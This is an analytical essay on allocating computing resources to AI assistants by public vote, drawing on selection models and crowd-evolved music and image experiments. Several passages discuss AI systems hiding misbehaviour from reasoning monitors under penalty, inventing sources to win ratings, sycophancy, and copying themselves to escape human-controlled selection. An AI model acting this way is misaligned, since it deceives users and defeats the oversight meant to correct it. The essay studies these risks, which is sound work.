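Display causes the same problem for rewards. Lo and Zhao don't include it in their reward model, but it is easy to add. If display lowers the payoff by 0.15 and always earns the reward, its payoff is $0.85+B$, against $0.90+sB$ for real help. At 80% accuracy, real help beats open self-direction only if the reward is at least 0.17, and beats display only if the reward is below 0.25. This narrow range widens to between 0.125 and 0.5 at 90% accuracy, and disappears below 75%. A rule that responds very strongly to ratings, such as winner-takes-all, is like a very large $B$, so with inaccurate raters it would tend to favour display.

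These calculations assume that looking helpful takes more resources than helping, but the reverse may be true for AI answers. Checking a claim takes searches and computing time that sounding sure of it does not. If display used only 0.05 in resources, it would grow at 0.95 under any penalty. Compliance could never exceed 0.90, so display would grow faster at every level of penalty or reward.

The assumption that display always succeeds is too pessimistic. With a severe penalty of 0.9, compliance would win again if raters caught display just over 4% of the time, or about 15% of the time if display took less effort. Occasional expert checks might catch that much even if ordinary voters couldn't, which would make severe penalties useful instead of harmful.

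There is some evidence that AI systems respond to penalties in this way. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it. The penalty came through training, not a public vote, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common it would be under approval allocation.

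Helpfulness secured by penalties can also fade after the penalties stop. With a cost of 0.05 and rewards that don't depend on behaviour, the ratio of always-helpful to self-directed systems falls by about 92% in 50 cycles. The decline is much slower when people still favour helpers to some extent. In simulations of three such cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 cycles but eventually settled at 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time to approach those levels ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles. Auditors who checked soon after raters became careless could therefore find almost nothing wrong.

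### Careful judging as a public good

Rewards reach the systems that really help only if enough voters judge carefully. Suppose careful voters are right 90% of the time and careless ones 50%, helping uses 0.10 units of resources, and the reward is 0.25 units. If 60% of voters are careful, overall accuracy is 74%, and helpers' expected reward exceeds non-helpers' by more than the resources helping uses. If only 40% are careful, accuracy falls to 66% and the difference is too small. Helpers and non-helpers do equally well when half of voters are careful.

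With 100,000 voters, a single vote will hardly affect which assistants grow, and careful checking might take each voter five minutes. Someone who skips the checking still gets good assistants if the others vote carefully, and one more careful vote won't help if they don't. Everyone therefore has a reason to skip the work, even if they would all prefer that everyone did it. Economists would call careful voting a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they contribute.

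Lo and Zhao model this as selection among people, in which judging carefully reduces a group's population growth. If careful and careless judges benefit equally from helpful AI, the share of careful judges falls towards zero from any starting level, and the help disappears too.

If careful judges keep some of the benefit for themselves, there is a tipping point in their number. Above it, careful judging makes AI more helpful, which increases the judges' own benefit and leads more people to judge carefully. Below it, AI becomes less helpful and fewer people judge carefully. The tipping point falls as AI becomes more important in people's lives, but if this happens slowly, careful judges may disappear before it falls far enough to stop their decline.

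Human generations last decades, too long to matter for a centre that reallocates processors every month. In practice, people would just stop checking, and tired raters may check less for reasons unrelated to incentives. But the distinction between private and shared benefits still applies. A visitor who tests two anonymous models with a riddle gains little from checking the answers, while someone whose assistant has just filled in a tax return has good reason to check it whether or not they vote. Ratings based on such checks should be more accurate, as long as the site asks for them after the user has finished checking.

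People may also lose the ability to judge. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that staying able to work without AI is a disadvantage in normal times but an advantage when AI systems fail. Selection then favours a level of independence equal to the chance of failure divided by the size of the disadvantage. If failures occur in 3% of human generations and the disadvantage is 30%, people choose independence only a tenth of the time. More reliable AI would lower this further, and with it people's capacity to impose penalties. Similarly, raters who use one assistant to check another may fail to notice errors that both assistants make.

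### Does breeding by a crowd work like domestication?

Lo and Zhao take the accuracy of human judgement as given, at least at first. The dispute over whether AI evolution resembles domestication is largely about how accurate that judgement is and what it can detect.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish traits partly because agents with fewer scruples have more options. An AI agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent with the rule "never break the law" can, and it can occasionally do better by breaking the law unnoticed. Companies that see months of good results will also reduce their oversight to save money, which gives the agent more chances to do this.

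This argument applies well to conduct that raters can't see. If an assistant makes a report look better by inventing a source, and nobody looks the source up, raters reward the invention. The argument applies less well to the power-seeking that worries Hendrycks most, because under approval allocation an assistant gains processors only through votes, and an open grab for control would presumably lose votes. An assistant could still gain processors by influencing the voters.

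Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication depends on who controls reproduction. By this standard, even house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. The ten assistants at the computing centre are thoroughly domesticated, because the centre assigns every processor they get. But Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select for lethal AI systems.

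Boudry and Friederich also give examples of consumers who wanted the right thing. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They credit regulation as well as customer choice for the industry's safety record.

An air disaster is also public, and people know which airline was involved. If an assistant deletes a user's files, the user may similarly punish it with a low rating. If it gives poor pension advice, the damage may not appear for twenty years, and the user may never connect it with the assistant. Allocating resources by approval should therefore work better against sudden, obvious failures than against slow or hidden ones.

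Breeders have also selected successfully without understanding how inheritance works. Boudry and Friederich compare today's poorly understood AI systems to crops before modern genetics, when breeders were "mostly fumbling in the dark" and new varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous. The people who ate those potatoes would soon have found out, but people who rate AI answers often get no such feedback.

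The two philosophers say the argument from deception is circular, because an AI system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from its selectors. Natural selection could explain the selfishness only if it built up over many generations without designers responding effectively, and the philosophers know of no compelling reason to expect that. Display in Lo and Zhao's model avoids the first objection because it requires no hidden motive, only systems that happen to look better than they are and successors that inherit the tendency.

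The second objection, which Boudry makes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception reduces a system's chances of being kept. That is plausible when a company detects the deception and would lose by leaving it in. Under strict approval allocation, however, a company that removed a popular but misleading behaviour would lose resources to one that left it in. Its incentive to remove the behaviour would have to come from something other than ratings, such as the law or its own standards.

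Müller and colleagues accept the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution but doubt that breeding is as safe as the comparison with dogs suggests. They use Tierra as their model of an "ecosystem" scenario. In this program, digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time with no human choosing among them. Parasites and deception evolved in Tierra, but allocating resources by human approval is a breeder scenario.

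Critics of the domestication argument object that users, hobbyists and competitors all select AI systems, so nobody is in overall control. They add that platforms may select for engagement even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry replies that breeding has normally worked this way. Thousands of people produced the medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without any central plan, and their different tastes made the breeds diverge. He thinks having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI will develop the same bad trait.

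Boudry's reply is weaker for approval allocation because an approval score combines everyone's votes into one number, whereas the dog breeders each kept their own dogs. The score would then select for whatever voters' different tastes have in common. If most people like some flattery, whatever else they want, the combined score rewards flattery most consistently. Separate scores for different groups or tasks would preserve more of the variety that Boudry relies on. Boudry describes current AI systems as annoyingly sycophantic and attributes this to pressure from companies, regulators and consumers, so he disagrees with Müller and colleagues more about feral AI than about whether people can breed bad traits. He compares selection for engagement to the design of addictive cigarettes, which he regards as a real harm that comes from human intentions. Voters under approval allocation might do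 similar harm without intending it.

Another disagreement concerns which traits people select. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the work from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeders chose animals for traits that didn't affect human control over their reproduction, such as milk yield in cows. People select AI for cognitive ability, which could also make it better at deceiving them. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

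But the rules of chess decide who wins, regardless of anyone's opinion, while approval allocation selects systems for their effect on the people who judge them. An assistant that gets better at explaining things to raters may also get better at persuading them of falsehoods, in which case $s$ falls as its explanations improve. Chess programs are a closer comparison for tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code that has to pass tests.

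In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that deception could lead from breeding to uncontrolled evolution, because an AI system that can deceive people gains leverage over them and might use it to copy itself. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. An assistant that could get processors that way would no longer need votes to obtain them.

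The operators of an approval scheme could check whether it is still a breeder scenario. Rana and Singh propose assessing an AI deployment for five properties: whether systems can create new instances on their own, whether their changes persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what outside tools they can use. A centre that redivides processors by vote would remain the breeder as long as it alone could create new instances. If it let the winning assistants use their processors to launch copies or rent outside machines, it would give up that control, even if the public kept voting.

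## Experiments in which crowds voted on evolving music and images

In interactive evolution, people's choices replace the computed measure of fitness in an evolutionary algorithm. A program that evolves bridge designs can calculate how much weight each design would hold. Nobody can write a formula for beauty, so a program that evolves images or music shows a person its candidates, breeds from the ones the person likes, and repeats the process with their offspring. Richard Dawkins bred drawings of imaginary creatures this way in the 1980s. Later projects put the candidates online and let thousands of strangers vote on which ones would breed in each generation.

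### How DarwinTunes bred music

In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) wanted to know how much listeners contribute to the development of music. Their website, DarwinTunes, had no composer and held a population of 100 eight-second loops of sound. Each loop had a genome, which Curzon, in *Music that has sex*, describes as a string of numbers encoding a small computer program. Running the program played the loop. The genome determined where the notes fell and which sounds were used for them.

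The researchers fixed many of the music's other features. According to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), every loop had four bars of four beats and used the Western 12-tone scale, so that it wouldn't sound alien to Western listeners. The researchers used sine waves instead of real instruments because someone who hates accordions, for example, might rate a good tune poorly just because it had one.

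To get a varied starting population, the researchers mated two random loops and let the descendants breed for 100 generations without listeners. Then they opened the site to the public. It played loops in random order, and visitors rated each one on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". MacCallum explained in KALW's *In Survival Of The Funkiest, Bad Music Dies First* (2012) that each loop played twice, so listeners had about 15 seconds to decide. Visitors couldn't see anyone else's ratings.

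New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes the breeding rule. Once 20 loops had ratings, the program discarded the ten least popular and paired up the other ten. Each pair had four offspring, which combined the parents' code with some random mutations. The 20 offspring then replaced all 20 rated loops, including their parents, completing one generation.

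By the time the researchers published, 6,931 listeners had given 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations, and the system had produced 50,480 loops. Loops received only about 1.7 ratings each on average, so whether a loop reproduced usually depended on one or two people. A listener with unusual taste might choose some of the parents in one generation, but other listeners chose the next ones, so only widely shared preferences had a consistent effect over many generations.

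### Whether the later loops were better

The ratings that drove the evolution couldn't show whether the music was improving. People tend to judge a loop against the others they have just heard, so a population of loops could get much better while its average rating stayed at three out of five. Bradley-Terry scores have the same limitation.

The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which listeners used the same scale to rate 2,000 loops drawn at random from the whole history. The listeners didn't know which generation a loop came from, but they consistently preferred the more evolved ones, according to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off for the remaining three quarters of the experiment.

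A public computing centre could run this test by keeping its old assistants and occasionally including their answers in current votes. It could then tell whether the public liked the new assistants better than the old ones or whether only the ranking had changed.

Two musical features rose along with appeal, rhythmic complexity and chord clarity, which is roughly how plainly the notes form a recognisable chord. Both levelled off at about the same time as the ratings. To check that listeners were responsible, the researchers bred other loops without any ratings. By generation 100, the listener-selected populations scored much higher on both features than the unselected ones. In one recording that MacCallum played on air, something like a kick drum had emerged in the bass, though nobody had programmed a drum.

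### Why the music stopped improving

To test whether the loops had stalled because listeners already had what they wanted, the researchers used the ratings to estimate which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity would be most appealing. The loops had stalled before they reached that combination, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

MacCallum and his colleagues then used the Price equation to separate the effects of selection and copying. They attributed most of the stall to copying, because the offspring had become too different from their parents. As an invented example, suppose the loops have an average appeal of 3.3 and the ten chosen parents average 3.5. If the offspring are as good as their parents, the average rises by 0.2. But if mixing the parents' code makes the offspring 0.2 worse, the average stays at 3.3. When this happens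 every generation, the loops stop improving even though listeners are choosing as firmly as before.

This wasn't a problem at first, because the early loops were close to noise and there was little to break. Later, a good loop depended on a tune and a bassline that fitted together. MacCallum told New Atlas that an offspring might get two tunes or two basslines instead of one of each. Random changes to a well-fitted loop also usually make it worse, and the loops may have become more sensitive to mutation. In response, the team changed the site so that similar loops bred with each other.

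The plateau is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to AI systems. Developers don't splice random halves of two assistants together, and reallocating resources involves no copying. With more faithful inheritance, selection by ratings could continue for longer than it did in DarwinTunes, for harmful traits as well as useful ones. Imitation is more like the mixing of loops, because a developer who copies a rival's warm tone without its judgement about when to drop that tone may end up with a worse assistant than either original.

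Claidière, Kirby and Sperber made a related objection in a published reply, *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (2012). They welcomed the attention to listeners but argued that the design emphasised selection at the expense of other features of human culture. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later review, says their main point was that guided changes matter more than random mutation in real music. Musicians change a song on purpose, often towards what they or their audiences like, and AI developers do the same with their systems. If developers aim their changes at winning votes, popular traits could spread much faster than they would through random mutation.

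### Pleasant, but not Mahler

The evolved music was pleasant but unremarkable. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, compared it to electronic dance music that was listenable and danceable, but said "you don't want to listen to them all night". MacCallum was satisfied that his team had made music more pleasing to Western listeners, but said that "more pleasing is not the same as a Mahler symphony". Physics Today's *Genetic algorithm produces music from cacophony* (2012) calls the result "inoffensive, jingly music".

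Pooled approval may have contributed to this. The ten best-rated loops out of 20 all had the same number of offspring, so a loop that listeners loved had no advantage over one they liked just enough to put it in the top ten. Suppose half of all listeners love a loop and the other half hate it. If one listener rates it, it has about a 50% chance of breeding. A loop that 70% of listeners find slightly better than average has about a 70% chance, so it will leave more descendants on average. Averaging many ratings could also favour the mild loop. If the divisive loop gets equal numbers of fives and ones, its average is 3, which is lower than that of a loop everyone rates 4.

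But the design limited what could evolve. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that much of what people value in Western music lies in how a composer develops material over a long period. An eight-second loop is too short for that, whoever is voting. The listeners were also self-selected, and Leroi suspected that many were "little ravers" breeding the kind of music they already liked. To find out how much of the blandness came from pooling votes, researchers would have to run the same system with one listener per population and compare the results.

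A second experiment suggests that a crowd doesn't simply favour whatever is easiest to listen to. In *µµµTunes*, Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014) started with 100 simple, random melodies and evolved them by asking visitors to a website which of two they preferred. The top 20% bred, and their offspring replaced the bottom 20%. About 7,000 comparisons produced 45 generations. As a control, they ran the same program from the same starting melodies but decided each comparison by a simulated coin toss.

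The researchers measured complexity by entropy, which is low when a few intervals or note lengths make up most of a melody and high when many different ones are about equally common. Compared with the control, the voted melodies became simpler in pitch. They repeated notes more, changed direction less often and used more of the consonant intervals of Western music. Their rhythms, however, became more varied. Voters apparently wanted tunes that were easy to follow but rhythmically interesting.

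The population also split into several clusters of similar melodies, which Sidorov and colleagues tentatively compare to new species or musical genres. This suggests that different styles may be able to coexist under a single pooled vote, at least for 45 generations. But chance alone can also produce clusters, since melodies with a recent common ancestor resemble each other. Sidorov and colleagues compared the other trends with the coin-toss population, but they describe clusters only in the population that people voted on.

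### Electric Sheep

In DarwinTunes, a loop's rating determined only whether it reproduced, because all rated loops were removed at the same time. In Electric Sheep, a screensaver that the programmer and artist Scott Draves created in 1999, votes determined both whether an animation reproduced and how long it survived. Electric Sheep is therefore more like approval allocation, where a popular assistant keeps its resources and influences its successors.

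The "sheep" are abstract, looping animations. Draves explains in *The Interpretation of Dreams* that a code of 120 numbers specifies the shape of each one. Users' idle computers displayed sheep and helped draw new ones. The server had room for about thirty living sheep and received a new one roughly every five minutes. It generated some codes at random and bred the rest from the current flock by mutating codes and mixing those of parents. Users pressed the up arrow to vote for the sheep on their screen or the down arrow to vote against it. Popular sheep lived longer and were more likely to reproduce, while the server deleted old sheep to make room.

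At those rates, an average sheep would last about two and a half hours, so few users would see it before it was removed. A sheep that survived longer also had more time to collect votes, so early luck could have become a lasting advantage if the server counted votes instead of measuring the rate of approval.

The voters were also an uneven sample of the program's users. The program ran only on Linux until October 2001, but voting with the arrow keys on Linux required a special version of other software that hardly anyone had. Two years later, Draves said that key-press voting still worked properly only on Mac and Windows. Linux users lent their computers to the project but had little say in what it bred unless they voted on its website. A public computing centre could make a similar mistake by putting its voting button in only some of its apps.

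In 2003, Draves hoped that more votes would help the algorithm turn randomness into attractive images more quickly. *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* (Draves, 2005) covers 11 weeks of operation. By then, users could also design sheep by hand and add them to the gene pool. Draves concluded that the system worked more like an "amplifier" of its human participants' creativity than like an algorithm that optimises a measure of fitness.

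Random variation and ratings were enough to turn noise into music in DarwinTunes, but much of the creative work in Electric Sheep apparently came from the people who designed sheep. Votes helped determine which of their designs persisted and had descendants. Approval allocation would probably resemble Electric Sheep in this respect, because skilled developers would supply the variation. The quality of the result would then depend heavily on what developers chose to submit, and they would know what had won before.

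### When use replaces voting

Voting interrupts what people are doing, so some systems treat use as approval instead. Galactic Arms Race, a space-combat game that Erin Hastings, Ratan Guha and Kenneth Stanley described in 2009, evolved its weapons this way. The game recorded which weapons players fired, bred new weapons from the ones they fired most, and left the new ones for players to find.

Firing a weapon is a fairly reliable sign that it works, because the player sees at once whether it hits anything. A weapon that only looks powerful will get the player killed, which is a good reason to switch. Players may also keep a weapon because it is fun to watch, but fun is a real benefit in a game. Use is a less reliable measure of an AI assistant, since longer conversations like those in Chai's tests may only mean that a chatbot is hard to stop using.

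### Creatures chosen by people and by an AI model

An operator could also save people's time by letting an AI model judge. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) compared human judges with an AI model. They evolved simulated soft-bodied creatures made of up to 49 square blocks, some of which expanded and contracted to make the creature move. The judge saw four snapshots of each of two creatures and chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly", "solemnly", "dynamically" or "motionlessly". Each population had 30 creatures, and the judge made 30 such choices to pick the parents of the next generation.

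In the main experiment, the judge was a small version of Gemma 3, an AI model that can interpret images as well as text. It judged every pair twice, with the positions swapped, and its choice counted only if it picked the same creature both times. Nine students then judged populations for three of the words, starting from the same creatures and pairings as the model. Each student bred one population for 20 generations, making 600 choices.

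The researchers measured agreement in the first generation, before the populations diverged:

| Word | Agreement in each trial | Average | Typical creatures the model bred | Typical creatures people bred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adorably | 43%, 53%, 33% | 43.3% | Walkers with legs, or bouncing blobs | Shapes like animals' eyes or bodies |
| Weirdly | 77%, 43%, 67% | 62.2% | Bodies with slits that open and close | Bodies that spread out widely |
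| Solemnly | 50%, 57%, 60% | 55.6% | Near-squares with hollow insides | Dense near-squares that hardly move |

Random choices would agree with the model about 50% of the time. With only 90 choices per word, the averages for "adorably" and "solemnly" could easily be chance, and even for "weirdly" one student in three agreed with the model less than half the time. The creatures still ended up broadly similar, possibly because the first generation had random bodies and few were clearly more adorable or solemn than others. Over many generations, inconsistent choices tend to cancel out, leaving the cumulative effect of the consistent ones.

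Consistent differences also add up. The model's solemn creatures were hollow, apparently because it selected for stable outlines and regular movement, while people selected for density and weight. An operator who replaces human voters with an AI judge has more reason to worry about a small, steady difference in taste than about random disagreement. Breeding a population with each judge takes more work than checking how often they agree on single pairs, but it can distinguish the two problems, which the pairwise check can't.

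The model's criteria also departed from the words it was given. When Miyazaki and colleagues asked for its main reason for each choice, it answered "fluidity" 46% of the time for "adorably". The creatures it bred for "motionlessly" resembled the solemn ones, and those it bred for "dynamically" resembled the weird ones. Instructions that seem clearly different to their writers can apparently produce similar selection pressures.

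The populations became uniform quickly. The researchers counted the positions at which the genetic codes of every pair of creatures differed. When parents were chosen at random, genetic drift in the small population steadily reduced the average difference to 33.9 positions after 50 generations. When the model chose parents, the average fell below 20 for all five words, with most of the decline occurring by about generation 20. When people chose, it fell to a similar level in 20 generations, though perhaps a little more slowly for "adorably" and "weirdly".

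Separate populations could still converge on different designs. In three of the five trials for "adorably", the model bred creatures with legs, and in the other two it bred blobs. A centre that ran several separate populations might preserve variety that would disappear within any one of them. But only one person judged each population in the human trials, so the study doesn't show how quickly a crowd with mixed tastes would make a population uniform.

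The students didn't know that their choices were breeding anything, so this was what Darwin called unconscious selection. Many nevertheless felt that the later creatures fitted the word better.

### What music and images leave out

In all these experiments except the game, being liked was almost the whole purpose of the things that evolved. A loop only had to please people for 15 seconds, and listeners can't be mistaken about whether they enjoy it. In Lo and Zhao's terms, display could not succeed, because looking good and being good were the same thing. The rapid early progress in DarwinTunes therefore shows that pooled ratings can improve what raters can perceive, but not whether ratings would favour a correct medical answer over a convincing wrong one.

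Music and animations also can't respond to the person judging them. DarwinTunes played the same version of a loop to every listener. An AI assistant reads what users write and can adapt its response to them, for example by praising their business plan or taking their side in a quarrel. Sycophancy depends on this ability, so it could not have evolved in DarwinTunes.

It is hard to tell from the experiments how long any of this would take with AI systems. At one generation a month, the 600 generations in which DarwinTunes improved would take 50 years, but the 20 generations in which the simulated creatures became nearly uniform would take 20 months.

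## Whether people select for novelty

Novelty-seeking means choosing an option because it differs from what the chooser has already seen. People may like an assistant more while it is new and tire of it after months of use, even if it works as well as ever. Over many rounds, systems that keep changing may gain a share of resources from systems that stay the same.

A brief preference for novelty can have a permanent effect on how processors are shared. Suppose assistants A and B are equally good and each has half the processors. A's developer gives it a fresh style, and voters prefer it 55 to 45 for one month before returning to 50-50. If each month's votes scale the previous month's shares, A rises to 55% and stays there. If a new style every month renews the preference, A has 88% after ten months, although no version was better than B. But if voters tire of the first new style and prefer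 B 55 to 45 in the second month, A falls back to 50%.

### Breeding pictures on separate branches

The best-known case of people producing novelty through selection is Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures that opened in August 2007. As Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder* (2011), a visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents of the next 15. Visitors could repeat this as often as they liked and then publish one image. Anyone else could then branch from that image, breeding from a copy while the original stayed on the site.

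Picbreeder kept every published image and used visitors' ratings only to help fill its front page. The front page also showed eight images at random, so visitors came across unpopular ones too. Secretan and colleagues thought that systems that merge everyone's votes tend to give mediocre results when tastes conflict. On Picbreeder, two people who disagreed could take copies of the same image in different directions.

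By August 2010, the site had over 85,000 visits but only slightly more than 500 registered users. It held over 7,500 images, 88% of which were branches of earlier ones. On average, users bred an image for 20 generations before publishing it, and the total was about 151 generations when earlier users' work was included. The images included faces, animals, landscapes and planets. The ten most common tags, such as "Face", "Alien" and "Fish", covered only 14% of the images.

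Secretan and colleagues studied the ancestry of the 763 top-rated images, which had at least three ratings and an average of 3 or more. Only 2% had taken 20 generations or fewer to evolve, and 20 is about as many as one person usually completes. A top-rated image had about four times as many top-rated children as the average image, so ratings were some guide to which images were worth breeding from. But most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents. If the site had allowed breeding only from its favourites, most of its later favourites would not have evolved as they did.

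Images bred for more generations weren't reliably more popular. The correlation between an image's total generations and its average rating was only 0.088. However, the average image had 1.4 ratings, and such noisy averages would make any real relationship look weaker.

The variety also came disproportionately from a few enthusiasts. Ten users published over half of the top-rated images, and one user published more than 2,500 images. Most visitors only looked at images. Picbreeder therefore shows what a small group of enthusiasts can produce when each can follow their own taste, but it is weaker evidence of what typical voters would choose.

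People can produce something new without looking for novelty. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley recalls branching from another user's alien face because he wanted more alien faces. As he bred it, the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and the picture became a car. He would never have picked the alien if he had been looking for a car. His choices led to something new because he was willing to follow a surprise.

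### Aiming for a picture directly

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when breeding has a fixed goal. They took six images that Picbreeder users had already evolved and tried to evolve each one again with the same algorithm. A formula replaced the human chooser and favoured images whose pixels were closest to the target's. Each generation had 150 images instead of 15, and each run could last 30,000 generations.

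| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

Woolley and Stanley argue that the formula discarded the images that would have led to the target. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People kept them because they were appealing in themselves, but a program that rewards resemblance to a skull would give them low scores, and a more exact measure of resemblance would score them even lower.

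The comparison somewhat favors Picbreeder users, who could succeed by finding anything interesting, while the formula had to produce one particular skull. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. The failure also depends on the method. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that later researchers reproduced Picbreeder images well with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its error. Developers train AI models this way, so they can often reach a known goal directly.

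Voters in approval allocation have no target picture, but they can still eliminate an assistant that would have led to a better one. Suppose an early assistant asks several clarifying questions before it answers. Voters may find this tedious and prefer its rivals, even though a later version that asked one good question would have beaten them all. A rule that quickly takes away the early assistant's processors makes that later version less likely to appear.

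### AI models as the choosers

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of its users. In each session, the model looked at up to 100 published images, branched from one or started from scratch, and bred images for 20 generations. It then had to publish one image. Other copies of the model rated the results. The researchers ran each experiment six times, with 2,000 sessions per run.

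With standard settings, the models produced a more repetitive collection than people had. They published dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone and kept branching from the same favourites. Their lines of descent also changed in smaller steps. One human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a similar line from the models went from a bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car.

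The researchers then changed one factor at a time. They replaced some choices with random ones, varied how many earlier steps the model could see, and gave the sessions different personalities through short instructions, such as to act like a bored teenager or to prefer images that look like whirlpools.

To measure variety, they picked 100 widely different images and calculated how far the rest of the collection spread around them. They did this once for the images' appearance and once for AI-written captions. A third score measured how well the collection matched the names of 1,824 familiar objects. Higher is better for all three scores.

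| Choosers | Variety in appearance | Variety in captions | Match to familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, standard settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
| AI, a quarter of choices random | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.088 |
| AI, no memory of earlier steps | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.082 |
| AI, full memory and a request for novelty | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.083 |
| AI, 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.086 |
| AI, 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.088 |
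| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |

Using many personalities helped most, closing about three quarters of the gap with people in how varied the images looked. Using ten didn't help, apparently because each personality kept returning to its own part of the collection. One, instructed to look for the red of terracotta clay, published a long series of nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, a session was less likely to find an image that suited its personality, so it often had to start from one made to suit a different taste.

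The other ingredients had drawbacks. Random choices increased variety but made the images less sharp. A memory of one earlier step, the standard setting, worked much better than none, but with a memory of ten steps the models kept producing soda cans seen from above. Asking directly for novelty did not improve the variety scores over the standard ones, and it made the images more abstract.

Even the result for 1,000 personalities is less impressive than it looks, because 10% to 20% of those images were noisy patterns that hardly appeared in the other experiments. Earle and colleagues suspect such patterns can be captioned in many different ways. The models were also instructed to aim for familiar objects, a goal that Picbreeder's users didn't share, so the comparison with people isn't exact.

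Every version of the experiment allowed branching, even the most repetitive ones, so branching alone is not enough to sustain novelty. Choosers with the same taste will breed similar things on separate branches.

### Copying what is popular

Picbreeder's users could ignore popularity, but people often follow it. People show conformity bias when they choose common options more often than they would by copying at random, and novelty bias when they favour rare ones. Youngblood (2019), in *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions*, looked for both biases in the drum recordings that musicians reuse in new songs. In the data, 14,387 artists reused 1,463 recordings a total of 38,500 times between 1987 and 2018.

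Youngblood measured how many new entries appeared each year in lists of the most popular recordings. If artists copied one another at random, the number of new entries in a list of length $y$ should grow roughly as $y^{0.86}$, so a top 100 would have about 7 times as many as a top 10. Conformity makes the top of the list more stable, which raises the exponent. The observed exponent was 1.13, which gives a ratio of about 13. This exponent may be too high, because the method can overestimate it when there are fewer than 40 years of data. But simulations of artists copying each other also fitted the data best when they included a weak conformity bias.

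Studies of other music found different patterns. Youngblood cites evidence of novelty bias in the dissonant intervals of Western classical music, conformity in the rhythms of Japanese enka songs, and random copying in people's choice of popular albums and artists. The effort needed to try something may matter, since a listener can play an unfamiliar song with one click but a producer has to build a track around a drum recording. Some individuals may seek novelty within a population that conforms. The hip-hop group De La Soul, for example, refused to sample mainstream artists. If outsiders start a style this way and their community then copies it, the overall figures will mostly show the copying.

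Music producers are more like AI developers than like voters. Voters who compare anonymous answers can't favour an assistant for being popular, but developers can see the leaderboard and copy the leader. Imitation by developers could therefore reduce novelty even if the votes were independent.

### Interest that fades

Companies that test changes to websites often find that people use a new feature heavily at first and then lose interest, which they call a novelty effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Microsoft's news site, msn.com. For some visitors, Microsoft replaced the button for Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly each day. The researchers believe people clicked because they expected their usual email page. Clicks on the neighbouring button rose by 27%, perhaps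 because people were checking whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying its users.

Use can rise because people are confused as well as because they are curious. It can also rise slowly as people learn what a feature is good for, which Sadeghi and colleagues call a primacy effect. A new assistant might do badly in its first month and better later, even if the assistant itself stays the same. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) reports novelty effects in many tests and lists big changes that users explore in the first few days among the most prone to them. A new AI assistant is usually such a change.

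A computing centre could measure the effect with a design that Sadeghi and colleagues describe. It would introduce a new assistant to one random group in January and to another in February, then compare the two groups' February ratings. Both groups would be judging the same assistant at the same time, so any difference would come from the first group's extra month of experience.

People can also tire of a chatbot they talk to repeatedly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Their social attraction to it fell, and they told it less about themselves. But in a four-week trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people's distress at being separated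 from chatbots grew by about two percentage points a week even as the chatbots became less appealing. Such a chatbot might lose resources if they were allocated by ratings but keep them if they were allocated by use.

### When a new AI model arrives

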